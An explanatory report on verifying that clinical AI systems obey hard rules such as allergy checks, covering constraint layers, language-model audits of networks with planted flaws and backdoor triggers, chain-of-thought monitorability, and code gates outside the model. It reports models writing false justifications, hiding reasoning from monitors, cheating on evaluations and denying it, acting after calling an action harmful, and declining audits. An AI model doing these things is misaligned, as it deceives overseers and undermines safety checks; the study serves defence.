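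Developers can add a final layer that corrects any output that breaks a rule, instead of proving that the trained network obeys it. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) does this by projection, which in the simplest case moves a forbidden output to the nearest permitted one. If a rule requires the first of two outputs to be at least as large as the second, and the network produces 3 and 5, the layer changes them to 4 and 4.

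For the tiny network, suppose the output must be at least 0.51 whenever a and d are both 1. The corresponding layer is

output = h + max(0, 0.51·a·d − h)

For an allergic 80-year-old who is ordered a penicillin, h is 0.48, and the layer raises it to 0.51, so the alert fires. For a 40-year-old, h is already 0.64, and the layer leaves it unchanged. If a or d is 0, the layer has no effect. The rule holds at every age, whatever numbers training produces.

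The layer works because its formula contains the rule itself, a·d. If the network always gave h = 0, the output would be 0.51 for every conflict and 0 for every other order, which is always correct. The trained part therefore contributes nothing to the guarantee. An auditor can trace the requirement to this line of code, as with any coded check.

The guarantee holds for every a and d that the layer receives, but it doesn't ensure that those values are correct for the patient. If the product table lacks a new brand of co-amoxiclav, d is 0 and the layer allows the order. If a second network sets a from the clinic letters, the layer applies the rule to that value even when it is wrong.

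When code cannot compute the whole answer, the trained part of the network can supply the rest within the limits set by the layer. Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points of a curve that had to stay out of certain regions. The worst violation averaged 3.16 for an ordinary network and 3.70 for one that was penalized for each violation during training. HardNet had no violations, and its error was less than a tenth of the ordinary network's. In a simulation of a vehicle avoiding obstacles, a conventional controller that corrected a fixed plan also had no violations, but its routes scored 948, against 519 for HardNet, on a measure where lower is better. HardNet was trained with the layer in place, which let it adapt to the layer's corrections.

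Each layer can enforce only certain kinds of rules. HardNet's basic version handles linear rules, each with a lower and an upper limit. There can be no more rules than the network has outputs, and no rule may follow from the others. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the rules overlap and HardNet's correction lands outside the permitted region. CAffNet's own layer accepts any number of linear rules by trying combinations of them, but 20 rules can produce up to about a million combinations. For nonlinear rules, *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the output repeatedly until the violation falls below a chosen tolerance, but the proof that this works requires certain conditions. All these methods assume that a permitted output exists, so they fail when the rules contradict each other.

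**Masking** suits a model that picks from a list. Suppose a model drafting a prescription gives co-amoxiclav a probability of 60%, doxycycline 24% and clarithromycin 16%. For a penicillin-allergic patient, the masking code sets co-amoxiclav to zero and rescales the other two to 60% and 40%. The model then can't choose co-amoxiclav, provided the code has the right list of forbidden drugs. If every drug the model can pick is forbidden, the code needs an instruction to return no drug. Masking is much harder when a model writes free text, because the model can spell out a forbidden brand name from several fragments that are harmless on their own.

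Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues (2024), in *PiShield*, made layers of this type easy to add. Developers write the rules in a text file, one per line, and the package builds a layer that makes the outputs comply. It can do so during training or afterwards, which would suit a hospital that can't retrain its model. If output 0 means "conflict" and output 1 means "stop", the line

```
not y_0 or y_1
```

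ensures that the network never reports a conflict without also stopping the order. It doesn't ensure that the network notices the conflict. If the network sets both outputs to "no" for co-amoxiclav and a penicillin allergy, the line is satisfied and the order goes through. One of PiShield's own examples has the same limit, since its rules can stop a network from reporting a traffic light as both red and green but can't tell it which colour is right. Even so, consistency helped accuracy a little. On a set of driving videos with 243 rules, the average precision rose from 0.288 to 0.303.

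### Starting from the requirements

Developers can apply these methods more easily if they write the rules down before collecting any data. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues argue for this order in *Machine Learning with Requirements* and criticise the usual practice of adding formal requirements at the end, if at all. If a network fails a check at that stage, developers may have to start the project again.

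Their evidence comes partly from the same driving videos. Six leading models broke at least one of the 243 rules in at least 89% of their predictions, whatever threshold the researchers chose for reporting a label. Some of the training data also broke the rules, for example by labelling a vehicle as both approaching and moving away. If someone had checked the labels against the rules first, the models would not have trained on those contradictions.

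In medicine, for example, the risk of developing diabetes within ten years can't be lower than the risk within five, because the ten years include the five. Researchers often train a separate model for each period, and nothing then prevents the predicted risk from falling as the period gets longer. A developer who knows the requirement at the start can instead have one network predict the extra risk in each year, using an output unit that can't go below zero, so that the total never falls.

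The statement "age must not affect the answer" would have been enough for the tiny network. A developer who started from it would have left s out of the inputs, so the network could not have treated patients of 40 and 80 differently.

In *Implementing requirements using ML*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson place formal verification after training and before deployment, and have developers return to the data or the training if a property fails. They also say that a safety-critical system must tolerate an occasional wrong output from its model. For a learned allergy checker, that means something other than the model has to stop the order when the model misses an allergy.

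## Looking for the rule in the weights and in the model's explanations

A formal verifier needs an exact specification, but most requirements start out as a paragraph of English. A language model can read that paragraph alongside a small network's weights and report where the two differ. In November 2026, two research groups tested how well this works on medical networks. Large language models have too many weights to audit this way, so the evidence about them comes from interpretability research, which studies the numbers inside a model as it runs, and from the explanations models write for their answers.

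### Four rules and eighteen planted flaws

Nusrat and Nusrat trained networks to screen requests for radiotherapy of the head and neck. Each request sets a dose for the target, which is the tissue to be treated, and limits for nearby organs. From eight numbers, the network decides whether the request can go to automated planning or must go to a physicist. It must escalate the request to the physicist if any of four rules applies:

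- **Rule A:** the dose required across the target is higher than the maximum allowed anywhere in it.
- **Rule B:** so much of the jawbone lies inside the target that part of it would have to exceed the jaw's own limit.
- **Rule C:** the limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows.
- **Rule D:** the request names an organ that nobody has outlined for this patient.

A missed escalation is the counterpart of a conflicting order that an allergy checker releases.

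The researchers planted one flaw in each of 18 networks with 433 parameters. In the training data for twelve, one rule applied only when another did too, so the network could take a shortcut and ignore the first. Three learned an outdated version of rule C that allowed a cord limit up to 3 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose) too low. The other three had a hidden trigger, a narrow condition under which a network departs from its normal behaviour. They were trained to overlook a missing organ if the target's volume was between 212 and 216 cc.

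Claude Opus 5.5 received the rules and the weights but no tools, so it could not run the network or any other code. It had to decide whether the network followed the rules, describe any exceptions, and return the smallest set of weight changes that would fix them. The researchers then tested every claim and repair on about 420,000 requests.

| Planted flaw | Networks | Found from the weights | Parameters changed in each successful repair |
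|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A ignored | 3 | 3 | 3, 3, 39 |
| Rule B ignored | 3 | 3 | 21, 24, 53 |
| Rule C ignored | 3 | 3 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Rule D ignored | 3 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Rule C shifted by 3 Gy | 3 | 3 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Hidden trigger | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Claude named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 networks (95% confidence interval 67% to 97%). It was not simply guessing from the protocol, because without the weights it picked rule B as the most likely failure all three times and predicted too many escalations, whereas the real networks made too few.

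The flaws that Claude found reliably were visible in individual numbers. A network that ignores an input tends to multiply it by something close to zero. For example, an allergy checker that computes h = max(0, 0.01a + 0.8d) and alerts above 0.5 stops every penicillin for every patient, and the 0.01 next to the allergy shows why. A shifted threshold appears in a unit's constant. In simplified form, a unit that enforces rule C computes

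w × (shortfall in Gy) / 10 + b

where the shortfall is how far the requested cord limit lies below the lowest achievable dose. The unit switches on when the shortfall exceeds −10b/w, so with w = 2 and b = −0.52 it switches on at 2.6 Gy. In the three networks with the outdated rule, the earliest such unit switched on at 2.5 to 2.7 Gy. In every other network that had one, it switched on at 0.03 Gy or less.

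Two simple statistics, one for weak inputs and one for switch-on points, found the same 15 flaws without a language model. However, Nusrat and Nusrat chose these statistics knowing which flaws they had planted, while Claude had to work out what to look for. The weak-input statistic would have missed the age fault in the tiny network from earlier sections, because that network's largest multipliers, 0.9 and 1.1, correctly belong to the allergy and the drug.

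### Why a sound network is harder to clear

Claude also read five networks without a planted flaw. It judged two sound. It judged a third sound only after 45 minutes, when the researchers demanded an answer, and called its verdict "a tentative reading of the weights, not a checked result." It reported a nonexistent fault in the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. Claude also judged one of the hidden-trigger networks sound, so one of its four favourable verdicts was wrong.

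Clearing a network is harder than showing it is faulty, because one wrong answer proves a fault, while clearing it requires ruling out wrong answers for every input. Each of these networks has 32 units that can be on or off, which gives up to 2³² (about 4.3 billion) cases, and Claude had to do the arithmetic in its written reasoning. The two unforced clearances took 16 and 38 minutes. Conditions were also worse for sound networks, because the interface's safety filter interrupted five of their eight audits, compared with one of 23 audits of networks with an ignored rule or a shifted threshold.

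The hospital repairs or rejects a network if the auditor reports a fault, but approves it if the auditor reports none, so a missed fault can reach patients. An auditor who finds one fault can still miss others. Four pilot networks ignored rule B, and Claude found and repaired that flaw in all of them. Of the requests whose only problem was a missing organ, these networks also sent between 24% and 28% to automated planning. Claude did not report this second flaw, which nobody had planted.

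Nusrat and Nusrat note that no efficient inspection of the weights can find certain hidden triggers, so finding none does not rule them out.

For these networks, ordinary testing worked much better. The researchers wrote the four rules as code and compared its decisions with the networks' on 399,528 requests. The sound networks made at most 3 errors, the trigger networks 354 to 473, and the others at least 10,523. Testing all 21 networks in the main experiment took 0.4 seconds. The requests all lay outside the trigger's range of volumes, so the test caught the trigger networks only because they had learned other errors as well, and it would have missed a network that made errors only within that range.

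Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that such code could replace the network. They treat their networks as stand-ins for models whose intended behaviour nobody can write down this precisely.

### Repairs that change three numbers

Claude's repairs removed all 16 flaws it had found. Each repair changed between 1 and 53 of the 433 parameters, with a median of 3. Fourteen repairs broke no decision that had been right before, while the other two turned 2 and 18 correct decisions into unnecessary escalations. The researchers also tried fine-tuning the networks, or training them further, on 200,000 correctly labelled requests. This repaired all 18 networks within seconds, including the three with triggers, but changed at least 378 parameters each time.

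A person can read a repair that changes only a few numbers. For example, replacing −0.4 with 0 in the tiny network removes the age fault. A reader can check by hand that the sum is then 0.8 for every conflict and negative for every other order.

A short list of changes can still do a lot of damage. In one of the trigger networks, Claude ran out of time, wrongly blamed rule B and changed a single parameter. The trigger remained, and the network missed 1,181 escalations that it had previously got right. Nusrat and Nusrat conclude that a hospital should test every repair against the protocol and then rerun its acceptance tests on the repaired network.

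Some repairs also worked only in the number format in which the researchers first tested them. To build a missing rule into a few idle units, Claude sometimes wrote weights of 100,000 or more. The 16-bit format that developers often use for speed cannot represent numbers above 65,504, and all eight edits with such large weights failed in it. In seven of them, the score became undefined for every request. The software escalates a request only when its score is above zero, and an undefined score fails that test, so the software sent every request to automated planning.

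An allergy checker that alerts when h exceeds 0.5 would fail in the same way and release every order. Developers can prevent this by having the software release an order only if h is 0.5 or less, so that an undefined score stops the order.

### The same audit with and without the weights

Claude had no calculator, so its difficulties could have come from the weights or from the arithmetic. Liu and Yang (2026) separated these two causes in *Computation, not weight access*. They trained networks on simulated patients to predict death within a month of a brain haemorrhage. Besides clinical facts such as age, most networks received ten invented laboratory values with no medical meaning, so that a language model couldn't guess their effects.

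In some networks, the researchers planted a threshold: each unit of one laboratory value above 6 added 0.9 to the log-odds of death, so a value of 8 multiplied the odds by about six. In others, they planted an interaction, in which risk rose only when two values were both high. GPT-6 Astra had to explain each network and write a simple formula that imitated it. A relationship counted as recovered if the formula reproduced its direction and at least half its strength.

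| What Astra had | Weights in the network | Relationships recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, no tools | 353 | 12 of 12 |
| The weights, no tools | 1,217 | 5 of 6 |
| The weights, no tools | 3,457 | 8 of 12 |
| A calculator and the weights | 353 to 38,401 | 27 of 27 |
| A calculator and the network's predictions only | 3,457 and 38,401 | 12 of 12 |

When Astra had no tools, it wrote that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned for the larger networks. Instead, it approximated the network around a typical patient with every laboratory value at 5, where the slope gives little information about a threshold at 6. With the calculator, Astra could run code on the network, and it recovered the relationship in all 39 runs. On the networks that Astra audited both with and without the weights, its formulas gave 97% to 108% of the true strength with them and 97% to 110% without them.

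Astra raised no false alarm in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship. Claude's record on sound networks looks much worse, but its task was harder because it had to vouch for every decision. A report from Astra counted as a false alarm only if it described a strong effect in one of the places where the researchers had planted one in other networks. Astra also listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships in each of these runs. These were real but small irregularities in the network, and an auditor would still have to decide whether any of them mattered.

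In a test closer to a real audit, Liu and Yang trained a network on data that under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying patients home. With the calculator, Astra identified the group in all six runs, including three in which it did not have the weights. A short script also found the group in under a second, but it put the age boundary at 70, and the researchers had designed its search knowing what kind of group to look for. On a network trained on correct data, Astra raised one false alarm in six runs.

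The wording of the task also mattered. Given a one-sentence instruction and no tools, Astra declined 17 of 21 audits and repairs. One reason was that nobody had stated what the group's risk should be compared with. This is less of a problem when auditing an allergy checker, because the requirement supplies the comparison. Astra stopped refusing when a longer instruction told it to choose a sensible reference and continue. That instruction also told Astra not to add statements about what it could not prove. An auditor should leave that part out, because such statements show the limits of the audit's evidence.

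Repair is the only one of these tasks that requires the weights, and Astra did worst at it. When Liu and Yang asked for the group's log-odds to rise by exactly 1.6 with no change for anyone else, Astra raised everyone's by 0.8. This minimised the largest error for any one patient but was useless as a repair. Given a calculator and a stated tolerance, Astra raised the group's log-odds by about 1.5 but still changed other patients' by 0.2 on average, which was slightly worse than a script did.

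### Looking inside a language model

Nusrat and Nusrat estimate that printing weights takes about ten characters per parameter, so a model with a billion parameters would take about ten billion characters. The work that prompted both experiments shows the same limit. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, GPT-6 Astra recognised from the weights alone that a network had been trained to play the video game Pong. But it could not tell which of two copies of a 270-million-parameter language model had been trained to agree with its user.

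Interpretability researchers usually study a language model's activations instead of its weights. Activations are the outputs of the model's units on a particular input, so they change with each drug order, while the weights stay the same. Reading them one unit at a time doesn't work, because the model spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for many concepts. In 2023, researchers began to map combinations of units, called features, to concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains that the early hopes for this approach faded because different teams mapped the same model differently, and because a feature that seemed to stand for "God" could also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text unrelated to religion.

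A feature labelled "penicillin allergy" would have the same weakness. It might activate at any mention of a rash, or fail to activate when a letter mentions hives after Augmentin. The auditor would have to test the label on many records, and testing the model itself already provides that kind of evidence.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific safety problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). OpenAI tried building a model that is easier to read. This experimental "weight-sparse" model is at most as capable as GPT-1 (2018), according to t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*.

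Simpler tools can still help explain a failure. A linear probe compares a model's average activations on two kinds of input, such as orders that conflict with an allergy and orders that don't, and uses the difference to classify new cases. If a model releases co-amoxiclav for an allergic patient while the probe indicates a conflict, the model probably had the information but didn't use it, and repeating the allergy list next to the question might help, as it did in the RxEval experiment. If the probe indicates no conflict, the model may never have connected the drug with the allergy. But the probe is itself a learned classifier that misses some cases, so it can't show that the model always applies the rule.

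### Stated reasons as an audit trail

A language model that explains each decision might write, for an order of co-amoxiclav, that the patient is allergic to penicillin and the drug contains amoxicillin, so the order must be stopped. An auditor can use this explanation as a record of how the model reached its decision only if the reasoning in it produced that decision.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gave a reason to expect this for difficult tasks. A language model uses its written reasoning as working memory, so it has to write out a long series of dependent steps. An allergy check takes only two or three steps, which a model can easily complete without writing anything. Newer models can also do much longer tasks this way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student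 about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

The written reasons can also leave out what decided the answer. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications. An allergy checker that tends to release any order with a pharmacist's approval might likewise give a clinical reason without mentioning the approval. But an omission doesn't prove that the explanation is false. Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without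 appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful were rated faithful by other measures.

Models have also become much better at changing their written reasoning on request. OpenAI once found it reassuring that they could hardly do so. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in 0.3% of cases. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reported 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both in shorter texts of the same length. These tests measure what models can do when asked, and AISI has no figures on how often they do it unprompted.

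After testing new models, AISI concluded that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, December 2026).

Giving a monitor the model's written reasoning can make it less accurate. In one AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and missed 19% of those that contained a violation. When it also received the full reasoning, it missed 51%. Exame notes that OpenAI published these figures without giving the number of records or an explanation. It adds that reading the reasoning has helped monitors in other tests. In Ghafouri's hospital simulation, the reasoning made almost no difference once the judges could see the agent's commands and the record system's replies.

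Asking the model afterwards is no more reliable. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI put five models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and that all five tried to cheat. When asked, they admitted the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. A model can also state a rule correctly and then break it. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that, in another AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 agreed that attacking a target would be harmful and then went ahead. An allergy checker that correctly explains why penicillin-allergic patients must not have co-amoxiclav may therefore still release it.

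Stated reasons are most useful as a source of new tests. If a model writes that it released co-amoxiclav because the patient tolerated amoxicillin last year, the auditor can delete that fact from the record and submit the order again. If the model still releases the drug, the stated reason was not needed for the decision. A hospital that wants fuller reasoning could choose a smaller model that writes more. According to the Russian business site Инк, OpenAI has found that such a model can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, but the smaller model needs more computing power.

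### Whether an auditor needs the weights

The decline of written reasoning has strengthened the case for white-box access, including access to a language model's activations. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes monitoring activations because more of a model's work may take place without appearing in the text. Taylor, giving a personal view, writes that auditors can usually find hidden goals that researchers have planted in a model, for example with white-box techniques or prefill attacks. In a prefill attack, which doesn't require the weights, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

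Liu and Yang's results suggest the opposite, since Astra did as well with predictions alone. They conclude that computation and the number of queries matter more than seeing the weights. They contrast this with the radiotherapy study, where they say black-box testing did worse than weight reading. But on the eight flawed networks that Claude audited both ways, it found six flaws from the weights and six from at most 150 test requests. The black-box audits took three minutes or less, although one of the six black-box successes, a trigger, counted only because the researchers tested its range of volumes so heavily when scoring the answers.

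However, the effects that Astra found without the weights were all common. The threshold affected 40% of the simulated patients, and the interaction mainly affected the quarter with two high values. The women farmers over 65 made up about 4%. The hidden trigger in the radiotherapy networks covered about one in 400 random requests, so 150 random requests would have had less than a one in three chance of hitting it. A miss that affects one conflicting order in 100,000 is far rarer. Liu and Yang's experiment therefore supports using black-box audits to find common faults, but it does not show how well they find the rare ones that matter for a rule that must never be broken.

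Reading the weights did not solve that problem either, since Claude found only one trigger in three. The strongest reason to ask for a small network's weights is that a formal verifier needs them, and a verifier can find a rare failure without hitting it by chance. Weights also let an auditor run unlimited tests in private. No verifier can handle a large language model. Access to its activations may help explain a miss, but neither experiment tested a network that reads text.

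A hospital that rents a commercial model without access to its weights can still ask the vendor to keep the version fixed, allow enough test queries and give notice of every change. An auditor could then repeat Liu and Yang's black-box audit on the hospital's own checker.

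## Putting the rule in code outside the model

An auditor who can't establish what a network has learned can ask the hospital to stop relying on it for allergy checks. The model may still suggest drugs, but a separate piece of ordinary code, called a gate, checks every suggestion against the patient's allergies. The gate is the only part of the hospital's software that can send an order to the pharmacy. The auditor then examines the gate and the possible routes around it, without needing to understand how the model works.

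### From proposal to pharmacy

Suppose a doctor asks an assistant built on a language model to choose a drug for a chest infection, and the model picks co-amoxiclav for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy.

1. **The model proposes a structured order.** It fills in a form with a product code, a dose and a frequency. The form has no field for the patient, because the gate takes the patient from the record that the doctor has open. A model that confuses two patients therefore can't pick the wrong allergy list.
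2. **The gate resolves the drug.** It looks up the code in the product table and finds amoxicillin and clavulanic acid.
3. **The gate reads the allergy list from the record itself.** The model has probably received a copy, but that copy may be old or incomplete, and the gate doesn't use it.
4. **The gate applies the rule.** This is the eight-line check, which finds amoxicillin among the forbidden substances.
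5. **The gate stops the order if it can't resolve something.** Reasons to stop include an unknown product, an allergy entry without a code, and a list that nobody has filled in.
6. **The gate writes a log entry, and only then sends a permitted order.** The entry includes the versions of the rule and the product table.

```
function GATE(proposal, session):
    patient   = PATIENT_OPEN_IN(session)
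    order     = FIND_PRODUCT(proposal)
    allergies = READ_ALLERGY_LIST(patient)
    if order or allergies is unresolved: answer = STOP
    else: answer = CHECK(order, allergies)
    LOG(proposal, order, allergies, answer, RULE_VERSION, TABLE_VERSION)
    if answer is RELEASE: SEND_TO_PHARMACY(order)
    return answer
```

If the log can't accept the entry, the function must fail there, before the line that sends the order.

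Step 5 follows a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called fail-safe defaults: a system should require a reason to permit something, not a reason to forbid it. The difference is easy to see in Datalog, a language for rules about a database of facts, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use to control agents. Leaving overrides aside, the allergy rule could take either of these forms, where ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

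```
Deny(order)  :- For(order, patient), Contains(order, drug), Forbidden(patient, drug).
Allow(order) :- For(order, patient), Resolved(order), ListComplete(patient), not Conflict(order, patient).
```

Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false. If a new brand of co-amoxiclav is missing from the product table, Datalog can't derive that the order contains amoxicillin. The first rule then doesn't apply, and if the system permits every order that isn't denied, it releases the drug. Under the second rule, the missing row leaves the order unresolved, and a system that permits only allowed orders withholds the drug.

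Ordinary data handling often replaces missing values with defaults. *Medi-Gemma* fills in missing numbers, such as a pain score, with 0.0 so that its dashboards keep working. A gate that did this with an allergy list would treat patients who were never asked about allergies as having none.

When the gate stops a prescription, it can return the reason to the model, which may propose another drug. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) describes a system for Chinese herbal medicine that checks prescriptions against 22 forbidden pairs of ingredients, dose limits for 15 toxic herbs and a list of 14 herbs banned in pregnancy. If a prescription fails, the model has to write a new one, and the code never silently corrects it. A gate that replaced co-amoxiclav with doxycycline would be prescribing without anyone having judged whether doxycycline suited the patient.

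An auditor can repeat any decision in the log by loading the versions named in its entry and running the check again. If the answer differs, the log or the code isn't what the hospital says it is. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026), a design for connecting agents to medical devices, also chains its audit records. In a typical chain, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so deleting an entry leaves a visible break.

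### Three conditions from 1972

Security engineers call this kind of gate a reference monitor. The idea goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. A reference monitor must be always invoked, tamper-proof and small enough to verify. Each condition corresponds to one of the auditor's three claims.

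| Condition | Auditor's claim | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | Coverage | Every connection through which the pharmacy accepts orders |
| Tamper-proof | Change control | Who can edit the rule, the tables and the log |
| Small enough to verify | Correctness | The gate's code and the tables behind it |

**The gate must always be invoked.** Saltzer and Schroeder call this complete mediation. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which examines the controls in software frameworks for agents, describes several ways to achieve it. The simplest is to put the gate at the single point where the framework runs all its tools. A scanner can then search the code for calls that bypass the gate, but it can't check the code inside other companies' components. The strongest is to have the network or operating system block every connection from the agent's tools except the one to the gate.

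The receiving system can enforce the same condition. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), cloud services reject any change that doesn't carry the broker's credentials. If a hospital's pharmacy system accepted only orders with the gate's credentials, it would reject orders from an outpatient program that someone forgot to connect to the gate, instead of letting them through unnoticed.

Hospitals are likely to overlook some routes around the gate, because they usually add it to software they already have. Anderson saw little chance of making a system secure if its designers had not planned for security from the start. He also warned against relying on "tiger teams", experts who try to break in. He knew of no team that had failed, but if one did, the system's security would still be unknown. An auditor should therefore list the connections as well as try to get around the gate.

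The check must be tamper-proof. *Agenra* (2026), a language for controlling what agents may do, lets an agent request an action but not change the policy or issue an approval. Approvals matter here because the requirement allows any order if an authorised person overrides the check. An agent working under a doctor's login could press the override button itself, and the log would show the doctor's name. Overrides therefore need a login that the agent doesn't have.

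**Small enough to verify.** The core of *Agenra* is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs about the code. An auditor can read an allergy gate this short, but the tables are much larger, and no proof about the gate's code would reveal a wrong ingredient name in them. The dictionary in *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions*, the app for rural Bangladesh, holds 27,880 brands. While the developers were building it, their software proposed 48 corrections to the spelling of ingredients. A review found that three were wrong, including one that would have changed 5-aminosalicylic acid to 4-aminosalicylic acid, a different drug.

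If the conditions hold, the guarantee doesn't depend on the model. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that whatever its monitor lets through obeys the rules, for any sequence of actions an agent might propose. The proof assumes only that the monitor intercepts every action and reads it correctly. Palumbo and colleagues also require the policy to express what its author intended. For the allergy gate, the argument is:

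(every order passes the gate) and (the gate's facts are true) and (the code applies the rule correctly) ⇒ no conflicting order goes through without a logged override, whatever the model proposes

None of the premises is about the model's weights, so the argument still applies after retraining, unlike a test record or a proof about the weights. If the hospital switched to a worse model, the gate would stop more orders, but it would not release more conflicting ones.

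*Stop Means Stop* considers the objection that such a theorem proves only that a gate enforces the rules if it enforces the rules. It replies that engineering, not proof, must ensure that every action reaches the gate. The theorem does prove little, but its premises are far easier to check than a network. An auditor can list the connections to the pharmacy, compare the tables with reference data and read the code.

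### A rule in the prompt, a second model, or code

The easiest alternative is to write the rule into the model's instructions. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works in computer security. Two models drafted responses to 200 real incidents from a security team in the financial sector, choosing from five actions. Two of the actions, isolating a computer and restoring it, required approval.

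| Model | Plans that broke a rule, no rules in the prompt | Plans that broke a rule, rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The same text made one model much worse and the other slightly better. Barbieri and colleagues don't establish why, but the overall results barely changed in three reruns. Newer models may follow such rules more reliably, but a hospital would have to test each version to find out.

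Giving a model the relevant facts isn't enough either. When Chen and colleagues repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt, 20 of 137 errors remained. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), GPT-5.3 recommended a withdrawn drug even though its search results showed the withdrawal.

*Trust but Verify* proposes a second model that audits the first model's choice and sends it back if the drug is banned. Barbieri and colleagues considered using a model as the judge but rejected the idea because its verdicts can vary and would need auditing too. They chose a rule engine, which gives the same answer for the same input, records which rule applied and doesn't change when a vendor updates a model.

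The engine removed 466 unapproved actions from 800 plans. Barbieri and colleagues report that no plan lost a step that the human analysts had taken. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the removals were harmless, because 431 of the removed actions were restorations, and the analysts' records contained none.

| | Rule in the prompt | Second model | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for the same input | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Yes |
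| Can interpret letters and conversation | Yes | Yes | Only by crude means such as word lists |
| After an update to the prescribing model | Test again | Test the pair again | The argument still holds |
| Best evidence for "never" | An upper limit on the miss rate | An upper limit on the miss rate | A reading or proof of the code, if its facts are true |

Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aletheia* for putting the rule in code, with regulators in mind. Aletheia is an assistant for clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. It runs a small language model on a laptop without an internet connection, and it must not answer questions such as what dose of gentamicin to give a 3 kg newborn, because a wrong dose could kill.

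Code therefore screens the clinician's text before the model starts. It refuses five kinds of request, including paediatric doses and prescriptions, when the text contains both a word that signals a request and one that signals a hazard. Refusing on a hazard word alone would also block ordinary history, such as a note that the patient received ceftriaxone at six. The screen also runs before Aletheia searches its stored cases, because a stored answer could otherwise bypass it.

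Walusimbi and colleagues argue that a refusal written in code is deterministic, testable and unaffected by retraining. They also argue that if a refusal depends on a model following instructions, nobody can demonstrate it to a regulator. This second claim is too strong, because a developer can test a refusal written in the prompt and report an upper limit on its failure rate, although that limit applies only to the version tested.

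Their evidence for the screen is also statistical. On 21 new questions, it refused all 9 forbidden ones and passed all 12 harmless ones. With nine forbidden questions, the true miss rate could be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. A regulator can read the code, but the code only matches words, and clinicians can ask for a dose in many ways. If the list contains "gentamicin" but not "gent", a doctor who types the abbreviation may get an answer.

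The co-amoxiclav gate compares ingredient codes from a finite table, so it doesn't have to interpret sentences. Moving a rule into code gives a strong guarantee only if the rule can be written exactly as code.

### Eleven rules and six models

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when code can state only part of a requirement. In a simulated radiology department, agents read patients' documents and wrote to the record, for example noting whether anyone had told the referring doctor about a finding.

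There were 48 invented cases, and 43 of them also had a version with a misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side for a collapsed lung. Six models worked through all 91 versions under three arrangements, which made 1,638 runs:

- **Permissions only:** the software checked access rights, formats and whether the entry was for the right patient.
- **Rules added:** eleven coded rules checked, for instance, that a cited document existed, was current and belonged to the same examination.
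- **Rules and model checker:** Gemma-4-31B also compared each entry with the sources.

The table gives the share of runs in which at least one serious error reached the record.

| Model | Permissions only | Rules added | Rules and model checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 16.7% | 15.6% | 14.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 27.1% | 21.9% | 14.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 20.8% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
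| Gemma-4-31B | 21.9% | 21.9% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.9% | 17.7% | 14.6% |
| Average | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% |

The rules didn't lower the overall rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Gemma-4-31B. The rate fell by 1 to 5 points for the other four models, but chance could explain the change for any one of them. The average drop of 2.8 points is also uncertain (95% confidence interval from a drop of 6.1 to a rise of 0.5). When the model checker was added to the rules, the average drop was 6.2 points, with an interval (3.0 to 9.5) that excludes zero.

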